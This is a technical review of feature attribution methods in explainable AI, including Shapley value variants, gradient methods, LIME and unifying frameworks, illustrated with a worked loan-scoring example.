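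The objection thus applies only when features are correlated and the model is flexible, but Hooker and Mentch note that this combination is very common. They suggest drawing the shuffled values conditionally or training a new model instead. These methods also distort the results, because they lower the scores of correlated features. In the example with the copied shoe size, dropping income and retraining would not reduce accuracy, so income would get a score of 0 even though it influences the loan score most.

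Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal. They distinguish the applicant's real income from the number someone types into the model. In the real world, income and shoe size may influence each other or share a cause. Inside the computer, only the typed numbers cause the output. To measure the effect of one number, an analyst should set it and leave the others as they usually are, which gives

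E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_M) ]

where Y is the output and "do" marks values set by intervention instead of merely observed. The right-hand side is marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, so efforts to "improve" the software by estimating conditional averages are a mistake.

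Sundararajan and Najmi add two problems with conditional removal. First, it can mislead fairness audits. If a bank removes a sensitive feature from its model, a conditional explanation may still credit that feature, and an auditor may think the model uses it. In their diabetes example, a linear model used only three of ten features, but the other seven all received non-zero credit. Second, it can fail when data is sparse. If the bank records every feature so precisely that no two applicants share a value, any one value identifies the applicant. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole difference, so income, savings and shoe size each average −1 across the orderings, whatever the model's formula. Treating similar applicants as identical helps, but someone has to decide how similar they must be.

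Supporters of conditional removal reply that credit for unused features can be useful. A model that doesn't use a person's ethnicity as an input may still depend on it through their postcode, and conditional values can reveal this. However, these values don't distinguish a model that uses a proxy from one that uses the sensitive feature itself. Supporters of marginal removal can reply to the extrapolation objection that the forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so the score describes the forest correctly. That is fair, but marginal removal still lets behaviour that no real applicant will encounter affect the explanation of ordinary decisions.

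Suppose a second bank uses the formula 3x₃ + 2x₂ + 2x₂x₃, with shoe size in place of income. As long as shoe size always matches income, the two banks give every existing applicant the same score. Marginal removal gives the second bank's applicant 0 for income, −1 for savings and −2 for shoe size, which shows that the formula uses shoe size instead of income. Conditional removal gives −7/6, −2/3 and −7/6 for both banks, because it uses only the scores of people who exist. An auditor of the formulas needs the marginal values, but a researcher studying the applicants has no reason to prefer one formula to the other and may be better served by the conditional values.

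Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, draw a similar conclusion and test it on two tasks. For the loan task, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender. They then replaced each applicant's features with their average values, one at a time, in order of their Shapley values. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the model's output changes when the feature is set to its average.

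In a genetics experiment, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also credited genes the lasso had dropped. The elastic net, another linear model, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so marginal values can achieve some of the same effect. Training a different model can therefore provide part of the benefit of conditional removal.

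### Estimating or avoiding the choice

Both kinds of removal remain in use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of TreeSHAP use marginal removal by default. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses conditional removal, arguing that the alternatives overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics.

Conditional removal is difficult in practice because it needs a separate conditional distribution for almost every set of features. *shapr* (2025) presents R and Python software with several ways to estimate these distributions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates them with models pretrained on large numbers of tables. Such estimates have errors, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that existing packages, including shapr, do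 not give confidence intervals with established guarantees for them. It develops a version of conditional SAGE to provide such intervals.

Marginal removal is unavailable to people who have a model's inputs and predictions but cannot query the model, because they cannot test combinations that are missing from the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions for people in this situation.

Other researchers use knowledge of how the features are related. *RelShap* (2026) covers features that are calculated from others, such as monthly income from annual income. If the annual figure is known, the method fills in the matching monthly figure instead of a random one. In a linear example, this moves half of the calculated feature's credit to the feature it was calculated from.

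Changing the summary can also help. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that place causes before their effects. If income determines shoe size in the loan example, income must always come before shoe size. Averaging over the three remaining orders with conditional removal gives −7/3 to income, −2/3 to savings and 0 to shoe size. The unused feature loses its credit, but only because someone supplied the causal direction. *MinShap* (2026) replaces the average over orders with a summary designed to address redundancy, because a feature that adds nothing once all the others are known can still have a positive Shapley value.

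What users find clear may conflict with what either side recommends. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts gave the highest clarity rating to the version of marginal removal that draws each missing feature separately, which creates the least realistic inputs of any version of marginal removal.

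## How are gradients and local linear fits related to perturbation?

Instead of removing a feature, an analyst can change it slightly. In the loan formula, raising the applicant's income from −1 to −0.9 lifts her score from −3 to −2.9, a rate of one point per unit of income. Raising her savings by the same amount leaves the score at −3. As the change shrinks towards zero, these rates become the gradient. A gradient method is thus a perturbation method with very small perturbations. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) discusses gradients alongside other tests of how a model responds to local changes.

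For the loan formula, the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is 3 + 2x₂ for income and 2 + 2x₁ for savings. For the applicant, these equal 1 and 0. Three other well-known methods build on the gradient. The last column uses a reference r of zero.

| Method | Formula for feature i | Purpose | Income, savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | find the effect of a tiny change | 1, 0 |
| Gradient × input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | turn that effect into a contribution | −1, 0 |
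| SmoothGrad | average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over n copies of x with random noise added | steady a gradient that fluctuates | 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at r + α(x − r) dα | divide the whole gap between prediction and reference | −2, −1 |

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* to show why someone might multiply the gradient by the input. A saver's capital in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is almost ten times larger for x₂, so the next dollar should go there. But x₁ contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000, which is its gradient × input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that this multiplication never gives credit to a feature whose value is zero.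 If zero stands for black, the heat map for a black ball on a white background leaves out the ball.

Smilkov and colleagues developed SmoothGrad because gradient heat maps of images look noisy. When they changed an image too slightly for people to notice, the gradient for a single pixel still changed sharply. SmoothGrad evens out these fluctuations by averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little difference. But they judged the maps by eye, which shows that the maps look clearer but not that they explain the model more accurately. For the applicant, SmoothGrad gives 1 and 0 at any noise level, because the gradient of the loan formula is linear and the noise averages out.

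Integrated Gradients addresses a different weakness, which is that the gradient can be zero even when the output depends on the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients also counts the slope between 0 and 1, so it credits x with the full change of 1.

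Occlusion has a similar form. Ancona and colleagues show that it equals the input times the average gradient as one feature moves from zero to its actual value while the others stay fixed. Removing a feature completely is therefore equivalent to adding up many tiny perturbations. When only the applicant's savings move, her income stays at −1, so the slope for savings is always 0 and occlusion gives 0. Integrated Gradients moves both features together, so the slope for savings starts at 2 and ends at 0. The average slope is 1, which gives a contribution of −1.

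Integrated Gradients matches the applicant's Shapley values because the only joint term in the formula is a product of two features, which both methods split equally. In general, the two methods differ. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two numbers, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the first number with the whole increase, while the Shapley value gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They also argued that certain axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides new sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of attribution methods.

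### Fitting a line to altered inputs

LIME needs no gradients, so it also works on models that have none. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation as the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy of the input, z′ records which parts of the original the copy keeps, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as too many non-zero coefficients. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) falls as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and a smaller width σ makes it fall faster.

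LIME is meant to help people decide whether to trust a prediction or a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

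LIME's output depends on the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs and their weights. In the loan example, a least-squares linear fit to all four applicants has slopes of 3 for income and 2 for savings. A fit to only the refused applicant and the two people who each differ from her in one feature has slopes of 1 and 0, the same as the gradient. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, so the choice of neighbours determines whether savings appear to matter.

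LIME usually switches features on and off. If "off" means zero, the model's outputs are the four average scores used to compute the applicant's Shapley values. With equal weights, LIME's coefficients equal those Shapley values, −2 and −1. Shrinking the width alone moves the coefficients toward the occlusion scores, −1 and 0, because the copies closest to the original come to dominate the fit.

With equal weights, the fitted line also predicts −3.5 for the applicant, whose score is −3. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found such mismatches throughout their tests of LIME. Their method forces the line through the model's prediction, limits the number of features and lets the user set how local the explanation should be. LIME's lines sometimes fitted the altered inputs better overall, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to the fact that they don't have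 to match the prediction being explained. A better overall fit doesn't make up for that mismatch when the goal is to explain one decision.

The weights can also make LIME unstable. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, consider an image divided into 20 patches, with the width of the weighting function set to 0.25. LIME switches each patch off with a probability of one half, so a typical copy loses ten patches and gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy that loses one patch has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷. The penalty then outweighs the data, so the coefficients shrink towards zero and vary from run to run. Tan and colleagues solve this by drawing copies close to the original, instead of drawing distant ones and giving them low weights.

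How far this diagnosis applies depends on the weights. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe a different default, based on cosine distance. This formula gives a copy missing half its patches about half the weight of the original. The penalty then matters little, but a "local" explanation also reflects images that look very different from the one it explains.

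LIME cannot detect some model behaviour at any kernel width. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, switching patches of the image on and off cannot reveal this.

### When different methods give the same numbers

Some of these methods provably agree under certain conditions. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to the input and fits a line with equal weights and no penalty. If both methods use the same noise, with variance σ² for every feature, their expected result for feature i is

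cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is the noisy input and cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly the feature and the output vary together. For the applicant, this formula gives 1 and 0.

The two methods agree in expectation, so they can differ when they use few samples. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, SmoothGrad needed fewer samples than the other method to converge to its expected value. The agreement also requires Gaussian noise. For the function x³ at zero, uniform noise between −1 and 1 gives an average gradient of 1 but a fitted slope of 0.6.

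Finally, the function must not jump. The theorem is stated for any function, but its proof relies on Stein's lemma, which requires a usable gradient. The bank's yes-or-no decision has none because it is flat on both sides of the threshold. SmoothGrad would return zeros for it, while C-LIME would still show that approval becomes more likely as income and savings rise.

Garreau and Mardaoui studied a looser connection, between LIME and Integrated Gradients on images. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a patch equals the sum of the Integrated Gradients of its pixels, whatever the weights. For other models, they compared the five most important patches under each method and measured overlap by dividing the number of shared patches by the number of distinct patches in the two lists. On small images, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers.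 For three large networks on more realistic images, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, far above the 0.05 expected by chance. The connection does not hold for random forests. Their outputs change in steps, so their gradients are zero and Integrated Gradients gives no useful explanation, but LIME still works.

Ancona and colleagues connected the gradient to methods that pass credit backwards through a neural network. Each unit in a network applies a function h to a weighted sum z of its inputs. The ordinary gradient uses the slope of h at z. Ancona and colleagues proved that two other methods do the same calculation with a different slope and then multiply by the input or by its distance from the reference. ε-LRP, a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation, uses h(z)/z. DeepLIFT, in its original form, uses the average slope of h between the reference and the input. Several equivalences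 follow:

- ε-LRP equals gradient × input if every unit is a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.
- ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a reference of zero if the network has no constant terms and h(0) = 0.
- DeepLIFT usually comes close to Integrated Gradients, but it can fail if the network multiplies features together, as the loan formula does.
- All of these methods, as well as occlusion, coincide if the model is linear.

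Linearity is the only condition under which these methods all match the effects of removing any set of features. For the applicant, occlusion reproduces the separate effects of removing income and savings, and Integrated Gradients reproduces the joint effect. No pair of attributions can match both, because the separate effects, −1 and 0, do not add up to the joint effect, −3. Ancona and colleagues tested image and text classifiers and found one network on which all the methods agreed. It was a shallow network that classified film reviews, and the methods agreed because it behaved almost linearly.

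### Eight methods as one approximation

These results link methods in small groups. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring eight methods under one definition, which they call local function approximation:

g* = the model g in G that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

Here G is a class of simple models, ξ is a random alteration to the input x, and the loss ℓ measures how much the outputs of f and g differ on the altered input. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues require that the average loss be zero only when f and g give the same output for every altered input. All eight methods use linear models and differ only in neighbourhood and loss.

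| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | x times a random number between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | gradient matching |
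| LIME | x with random features set to zero, exponential weights | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | x with features set to zero one at a time | squared error |

Gradient matching compares the slopes of f and g instead of their outputs, which is why a method that only averages gradients can count as fitting a line. A line has the same slopes everywhere, so fitting it means finding the one set of slopes closest, in squared distance, to the gradients of f at all the altered inputs. That set is the mean of those gradients, which is SmoothGrad. If the alteration multiplies x instead of adding to it, and the altered inputs lie between zero and x, the same argument yields Integrated Gradients with a zero reference.

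Occlusion fits the definition least naturally. Its line is fitted to the drop in the output when a feature is removed, not to the output itself. It also has exactly one altered input for each coefficient, so the fit is always exact rather than an approximation. The shared definition shows which choices separate the other seven methods, which is why *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts it as the common framework for feature attribution.

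Han and colleagues checked the correspondence on two datasets, one with health and economic data for predicting life expectancy and one with applications for home-equity credit. They explained 100 predictions twice, once with standard software and once with their own definition, and the two versions of each method gave very similar results. The methods also formed two clusters, one with SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and the other with LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input.

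Several popular methods do not fit. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, so the function alone cannot determine their results. Consider two small networks:

- a = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- b = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

Networks a and b produce equal outputs for every input. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives x₁ and x₂ contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in a, but 2 and −1 in b. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

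Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through a network, has the same defect. Han and colleagues also cite work showing that its pictures are largely independent of the model it is meant to explain. They exclude Grad-CAM on similar grounds. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map by weighting the patterns in a late layer of an image network. A simpler reason to exclude it is that its result depends on the layer as well as on the function. These exclusions apply to the methods in general, but on a network made only of ReLUs, ε-LRP gives the same numbers as gradient × input, which is inside the framework.

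### Choosing a neighbourhood

Han and colleagues use their definition to prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest possible value of a simple model's largest error over all inputs. For the loan formula, the best line is 3x₁ + 2x₂, which is wrong by two points for every applicant, so d is two points. According to the theorem, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood has an error of at least d somewhere in another neighbourhood of the same input.

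The proof draws a straight line from the input being explained to the input where the explanation is most wrong, and uses the points on that line as the new neighbourhood. Every simple model has a largest error of at least d, so the explanation's error at that worst input is at least d. In the loan example, the linear model x₁ − 2 is exactly right for the refused applicant and her two closest neighbours, but for the successful applicant it predicts −1 instead of 7, an error of eight points.

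The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The new neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody would submit, and the theorem concerns the largest error there, whereas the methods minimise the average error. It rules out an explanation that is accurate everywhere, but not one that is accurate where the user needs it. Han and colleagues likewise conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood.

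*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that if the model could be any polynomial, its gradient at one input is compatible with any yes-or-no labels at any finite number of other inputs. For example, a bank that scored people by x₁ − 2 would give the applicant the same −3 and the same gradient as the real bank, but would refuse everyone. The gradient becomes informative about other inputs if the analyst knows that the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly.

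Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing among methods, which they call model recovery. If the model is simple enough to belong to G, the explanation should reproduce it. Suppose the bank drops the joint term and uses 3x₁ + 2x₂. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 3 and 2, so they pass. The other five methods return −3 and −2, the coefficients multiplied by the applicant's values, so they fail on continuous data. Integrated Gradients would pass without its final multiplication by the input. Methods that switch features on and off can fail more seriously. For example, sin(πx) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a method that tries only those two values cannot detect that x matters.

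For continuous data, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the three methods that pass the test, or modified versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. For features with only two values, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. This advice suits the bank, whose applicants have either low or high income, never −0.9. But as a general standard, the test favours people who want a model's coefficients. Someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed to a score should prefer −3 and −2, as in the investment example.

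In an experiment with linear regression on the life-expectancy data, Han and colleagues confirmed which methods recover the coefficients. In another experiment, they altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, counting a smaller change as better. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The tests on handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

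## Why do attribution methods give different numbers for the same prediction?

For the same refused applicant, some methods assign −3 to income and −2 to savings, others assign −2 and −1, and others assign −1 and 0. All three pairs can be calculated from the four average scores used to calculate her Shapley values: 0 when nothing is known, −3 when only her low income is known, −2 when only her low savings are known, and −3 when both are known.

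A functional decomposition shows where the answers part. It writes the model as a constant plus single-feature effects plus interactions, and we can build it from the four averages:

- The constant is the average score without any information, 0.
- The effect of income alone is −3 − 0 = −3.
- The effect of savings alone is −2 − 0 = −2.
- The interaction is what these three parts leave unexplained in her actual score: −3 − (0 − 3 − 2) = +2.

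In this model, the parts are the terms 3x₁, 2x₂ and 2x₁x₂ at her values. The interaction is positive because her two disadvantages overlap. The three answers differ only in how much of the interaction's +2 each feature receives.

| Share of the interaction given to each feature | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| half | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| all | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the middle row adds up to her score, because the first row leaves out the interaction and the last counts it twice. The other two rows are also correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much our estimate of her score changes if we learn only one fact about her, and the last measures how much it changes if we know everything about her and then forget one fact.

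### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of features. For a value function v, they measure the interaction of a set of features S with the Möbius transform:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For income and savings together, this is −3 − (−3) − (−2) + 0 = 2. Game theorists call the same quantity the Harsanyi dividend. It is the part of v(S) that no smaller group of features accounts for, and for a single prediction it equals the corresponding part of the functional decomposition.

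A feature i can then receive three kinds of credit:

- The pure effect is m({i}), which equals v({i}) − v(∅).
- The partial effect is the sum of m(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain i. This is the Shapley value.
- The full effect is the sum of m(S) over the same sets. It equals v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the set of all features.

Suppose a model is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with independent features that average zero. The pure effect of x₁ is x₁, its partial effect is x₁ + ½x₁x₂ + ⅓x₁x₂x₃, and its full effect is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

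The analyst still has to choose v. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways of averaging features out: a fixed baseline, marginal removal and conditional removal. They also distinguish three games, which determine what v measures:

- The local game measures the prediction for one person, averaged over the missing features.
- The sensitivity game measures how much these averaged predictions vary across the population.
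- The risk game measures the model's expected error, with a minus sign so that a higher value is better.

In the risk game, which is based on the errors behind the loan model's SAGE scores, income has a pure effect of 9, a partial effect of 11 and a full effect of 13. The corresponding effects for savings are 4, 6 and 8. The full effects are the largest because the interaction, which is 4, has the same sign as the single-feature effects. They were the smallest for the applicant's own score, where the interaction had the opposite sign.

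These choices form a grid in which most of the methods discussed so far have a place, along with some new ones.

| Removal | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | ArchAttribute | baseline SHAP, Integrated Gradients | occlusion |
| Marginal | partial dependence plot | SHAP in most software | permutation importance |
| Conditional | M plot | SHAP as first defined, SAGE | PredDiff |

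ArchAttribute starts from the baseline and switches one feature, or one group of features, to its actual value. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one feature varies. An M plot does the same but, at each value, averages only over people who have that value. Both show pure effects once the analyst subtracts the overall mean. PredDiff resembles occlusion, but replaces a feature with values that are likely given the others.

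In the loan model, every local method in a column gives the same numbers. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the three kinds of removal give the same results if the features are independent, the baseline is their mean and no term contains a power such as x₁². The loan formula meets all three conditions.

Two of the framework's classifications apply only to certain versions of a method. Permutation importance is a full effect in the risk game only in its averaged form, not in Breiman's original procedure. TreeSHAP is conditional only in the version that weights branches by training data.

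### When a copied feature looks like an interaction

If features are correlated, the Möbius transform can produce interactions that the formula does not contain. In the example where shoe size copies income but does not appear in the formula, conditional removal gives an average score of −3 given low income, −3 given small shoes, −3 given both, and 0 when neither feature is known. The interaction between income and shoe size is −3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +3, which corrects for counting the same information twice.

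*InstaSHAP* calls this kind of interaction redundancy and the genuine kind synergy. It tells them apart by checking whether the interaction term rises and falls with the model's output across the population. The term for income and savings, 2x₁x₂, does, so it is synergy, while the term for income and shoe size, −3x₁, moves in the opposite direction, so it is redundancy. A Shapley value mixes the two kinds because it divides every interaction equally among the features involved. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attributions* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2025) makes the same criticism of global importance scores, which merge both effects with a feature's own contribution.

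### Gradient methods and Taylor interactions

Gradient methods do not remove features, so placing them in the grid requires another approach. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) provides one by expanding the model as a Taylor series around the baseline. A Taylor series rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms such as 3x₁, 2x₁x₂ or x₁²x₂, where each x is a feature's difference from its baseline value. Terms with one feature are called independent effects, and terms with several are called Taylor interactions.

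Setting a feature to its baseline zeroes every term in the series that contains that feature. The terms that involve exactly the features in S therefore add up to m(S) under baseline removal. The series divides each interaction more finely than the Möbius transform does, which is why Integrated Gradients differs from the Shapley value.

With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides a polynomial term among its features in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features it contains. For the term x₁²x₂, the gradient for x₁ multiplied by x₁ is 2x₁²x₂, and the same product for x₂ is x₁²x₂. Averaging the gradients along the straight path from the baseline divides both products by three, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ two thirds of the term and x₂ one third. The Shapley value gives each of them half. The two methods agree on 2x₁x₂ because its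 exponents are equal.

Gradient × input skips the averaging, so it credits x₁ with twice the whole term and x₂ with the whole term. Fumagalli and colleagues call this "more than full". In the loan formula, where every exponent is 1, it gives the full effects, −1 and 0. Deng and colleagues instead describe the method as crediting only a single-feature effect, because they treat it as explaining a linear approximation of the model. That description is consistent, but it obscures that the gradient already contains the interaction.

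Deng and colleagues also propose three principles for judging the fourteen methods. The expansion should leave little of the model unexplained, a feature should get no credit from terms it does not appear in, and the credits from each term should add up to that term. By their account, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy all three. Occlusion fails the third because it gives every feature in an interaction full credit for it. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation fails the second because it can give a feature credit for an interaction between other features.

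To check their derivations, Deng and colleagues compared the actual attributions from seven methods with those predicted by the derived formulas, using models trained on handwritten digits. The average error was at most 0.16% for a polynomial model and 2.69% for a small neural network. They used only first- and second-order Taylor terms, and their baseline was a noisy copy of the input. Such a short expansion is most accurate close to its starting point, so the test is weaker evidence for distant baselines such as a black image. They also left out the methods that pass credit backwards, for which the formulas describe one layer at a time. ReLU networks have no Taylor series at their kinks, and the paper treats them only through smooth approximations.

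### Three demonstrations

Fumagalli and colleagues first applied their framework to a formula they had chosen themselves:

F = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

There is also a fourth feature, which the formula does not use. All four follow bell-shaped distributions with mean zero, and the correlation between any two is 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The researchers fitted a model with the right terms to 10,000 samples and explained its prediction for someone whose features all equal 1.

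When the features are uncorrelated, the three kinds of removal give the same results. The formula implies pure effects of 2, 2, 2 and 0 for the four features, partial effects of about 2.8, 2.8, 2.3 and 0, and full effects of 4, 4, 3 and 0. The increase from pure to full effects shows that the first three features interact, and the smaller increase for x₃ shows that it takes part in fewer interactions.

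With conditional removal at a correlation of 0.9, the pure effects become almost equal, about 6.5 for each of the first three features and 6.4 for the unused one, because each feature contains most of the information in the others. The full effects fall below 0.15 because the remaining features can stand in for the missing one. Every feature therefore looks important if judged only by its pure effect and unimportant if judged only by its full effect.

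Correlations affect marginal removal less, but they still raise the pure effect of x₃ from 2 to 2.9, because marginal removal keeps the correlation between x₁ and x₂ when it averages over both of them. Correlations do not affect baseline removal.

The second demonstration used a model of Californian house prices built from many decision trees. In the sensitivity game with marginal removal, latitude and longitude had strong pure effects and a negative interaction, which Fumagalli and colleagues interpreted as redundancy. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with location, so an analyst who ranked features by pure effects would have dismissed it. The negative interaction also shows that these quantities are not always variances, which can't be negative. If the features were independent, each interaction in this game would be the variance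 of one part of the decomposition, but correlations add other terms.

The third demonstration explained how a language model trained on film reviews scored the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Scores run from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. The sentence scored about 0.81, and a sentence with every word masked scored about 0.54, so the model's score is positive even without any words as input.

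"Enjoyable" had a positive pure effect, and "bad", "but" and "acting" had negative ones, yet the Shapley value of "but" was positive. "But" had strongly positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable", which makes sense because readers take "but" as a cue to discount the criticism and attend to the praise. A single score for "but", whether positive or negative, would not have shown these interactions.

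Fumagalli and colleagues suggest that the negative effect of "acting" may reveal a bias in the model. The model may also be responding to a strange input, since the pure effect comes from a sentence in which "acting" is the only visible word. The three demonstrations show that the choice of effect can change an explanation's message, but they don't test whether people who follow the framework choose better explanations.

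### Choosing an effect, and paying for it

Fumagalli and colleagues turn the framework into four questions for practitioners. The answers also determine how often the analyst has to run the model.

| Question | Options | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What are we explaining? | one prediction or the whole model | the whole model requires repeating the local calculation across a dataset |
| Whose influence do we report? | single features, groups or interactions | a pure or full interaction of s features needs 2ˢ values of v |
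| How do we fill in missing features? | baseline, marginal or conditional | one model call per value for a baseline, many for the others |
| How much of the interactions do we include? | none, a share or all | two values of v for the pure or full effect of a feature or group, 2ᵈ for exact partial effects with d features |

Their experiments averaged over 512 samples for each value under marginal removal. With ten features, the full effect of one feature would take 513 model calls, one for the actual prediction and 512 for the average without that feature. Exact Shapley values would take about 524,000 calls. An analyst who has made those calls can compute every other effect in the local game from the same values, without calling the model again.

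Partial effects take much less time to compute for some models. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025) study one such statistical model in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*. The model already consists of separate single-feature effects and interactions, so they can compute exact Shapley values in a time that grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature. This saving is not available for an arbitrary neural network because it does not come with such a decomposition.

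The framework has acknowledged limits. It excludes counterfactual explanations and only partly covers LIME, because LIME weights altered inputs by their distance from the original. Some gradient methods divide interactions more finely than the grid can show. The framework also excludes retraining, because a retrained model depends on the fitting procedure as well as the features.

An analyst can look for parts of the population in which the effects agree, instead of choosing among them. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove in *GRANITE* that if two methods use the same v, the gap between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of that feature's interactions. Their algorithm therefore splits the population into regions with weak interactions. To reconcile marginal with conditional removal, it looks for regions where the features depend less on one another.

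In the loan model, we can split the applicants by savings. Among those with low savings, the formula becomes x₁ − 2, which has no interaction, so the pure, partial and full effects of the applicant's low income are all −1. But the baseline is now −2, the mean score of people with low savings, and her savings get an attribution of zero because everyone in the group has the same savings level. The split removes the disagreement by comparing her with people who have low savings, which helps only if the bank wants that comparison.

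### Does the equal split deserve its status?

The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between income and savings, but the decomposition does not determine the split, and many others also account for the applicant's whole score. If income receives a share s of the +2 and savings receive the rest, income gets −3 + 2s and savings get −2s, which always add up to −3. Income gets the whole −3 when s is 0, but savings appear to matter more than income when s is more than three quarters.

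*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that machine learning researchers have given the equal split too much authority. It describes two large families of alternatives that satisfy efficiency. Methods in the Harsanyi set divide each interaction among the features involved, in any proportions. Methods in the Weber set average a feature's contributions over orders of arrival, but some orders can be more likely than others. The Shapley value belongs to both families. It is the Harsanyi method with equal shares and the Weber method with equally likely orders.

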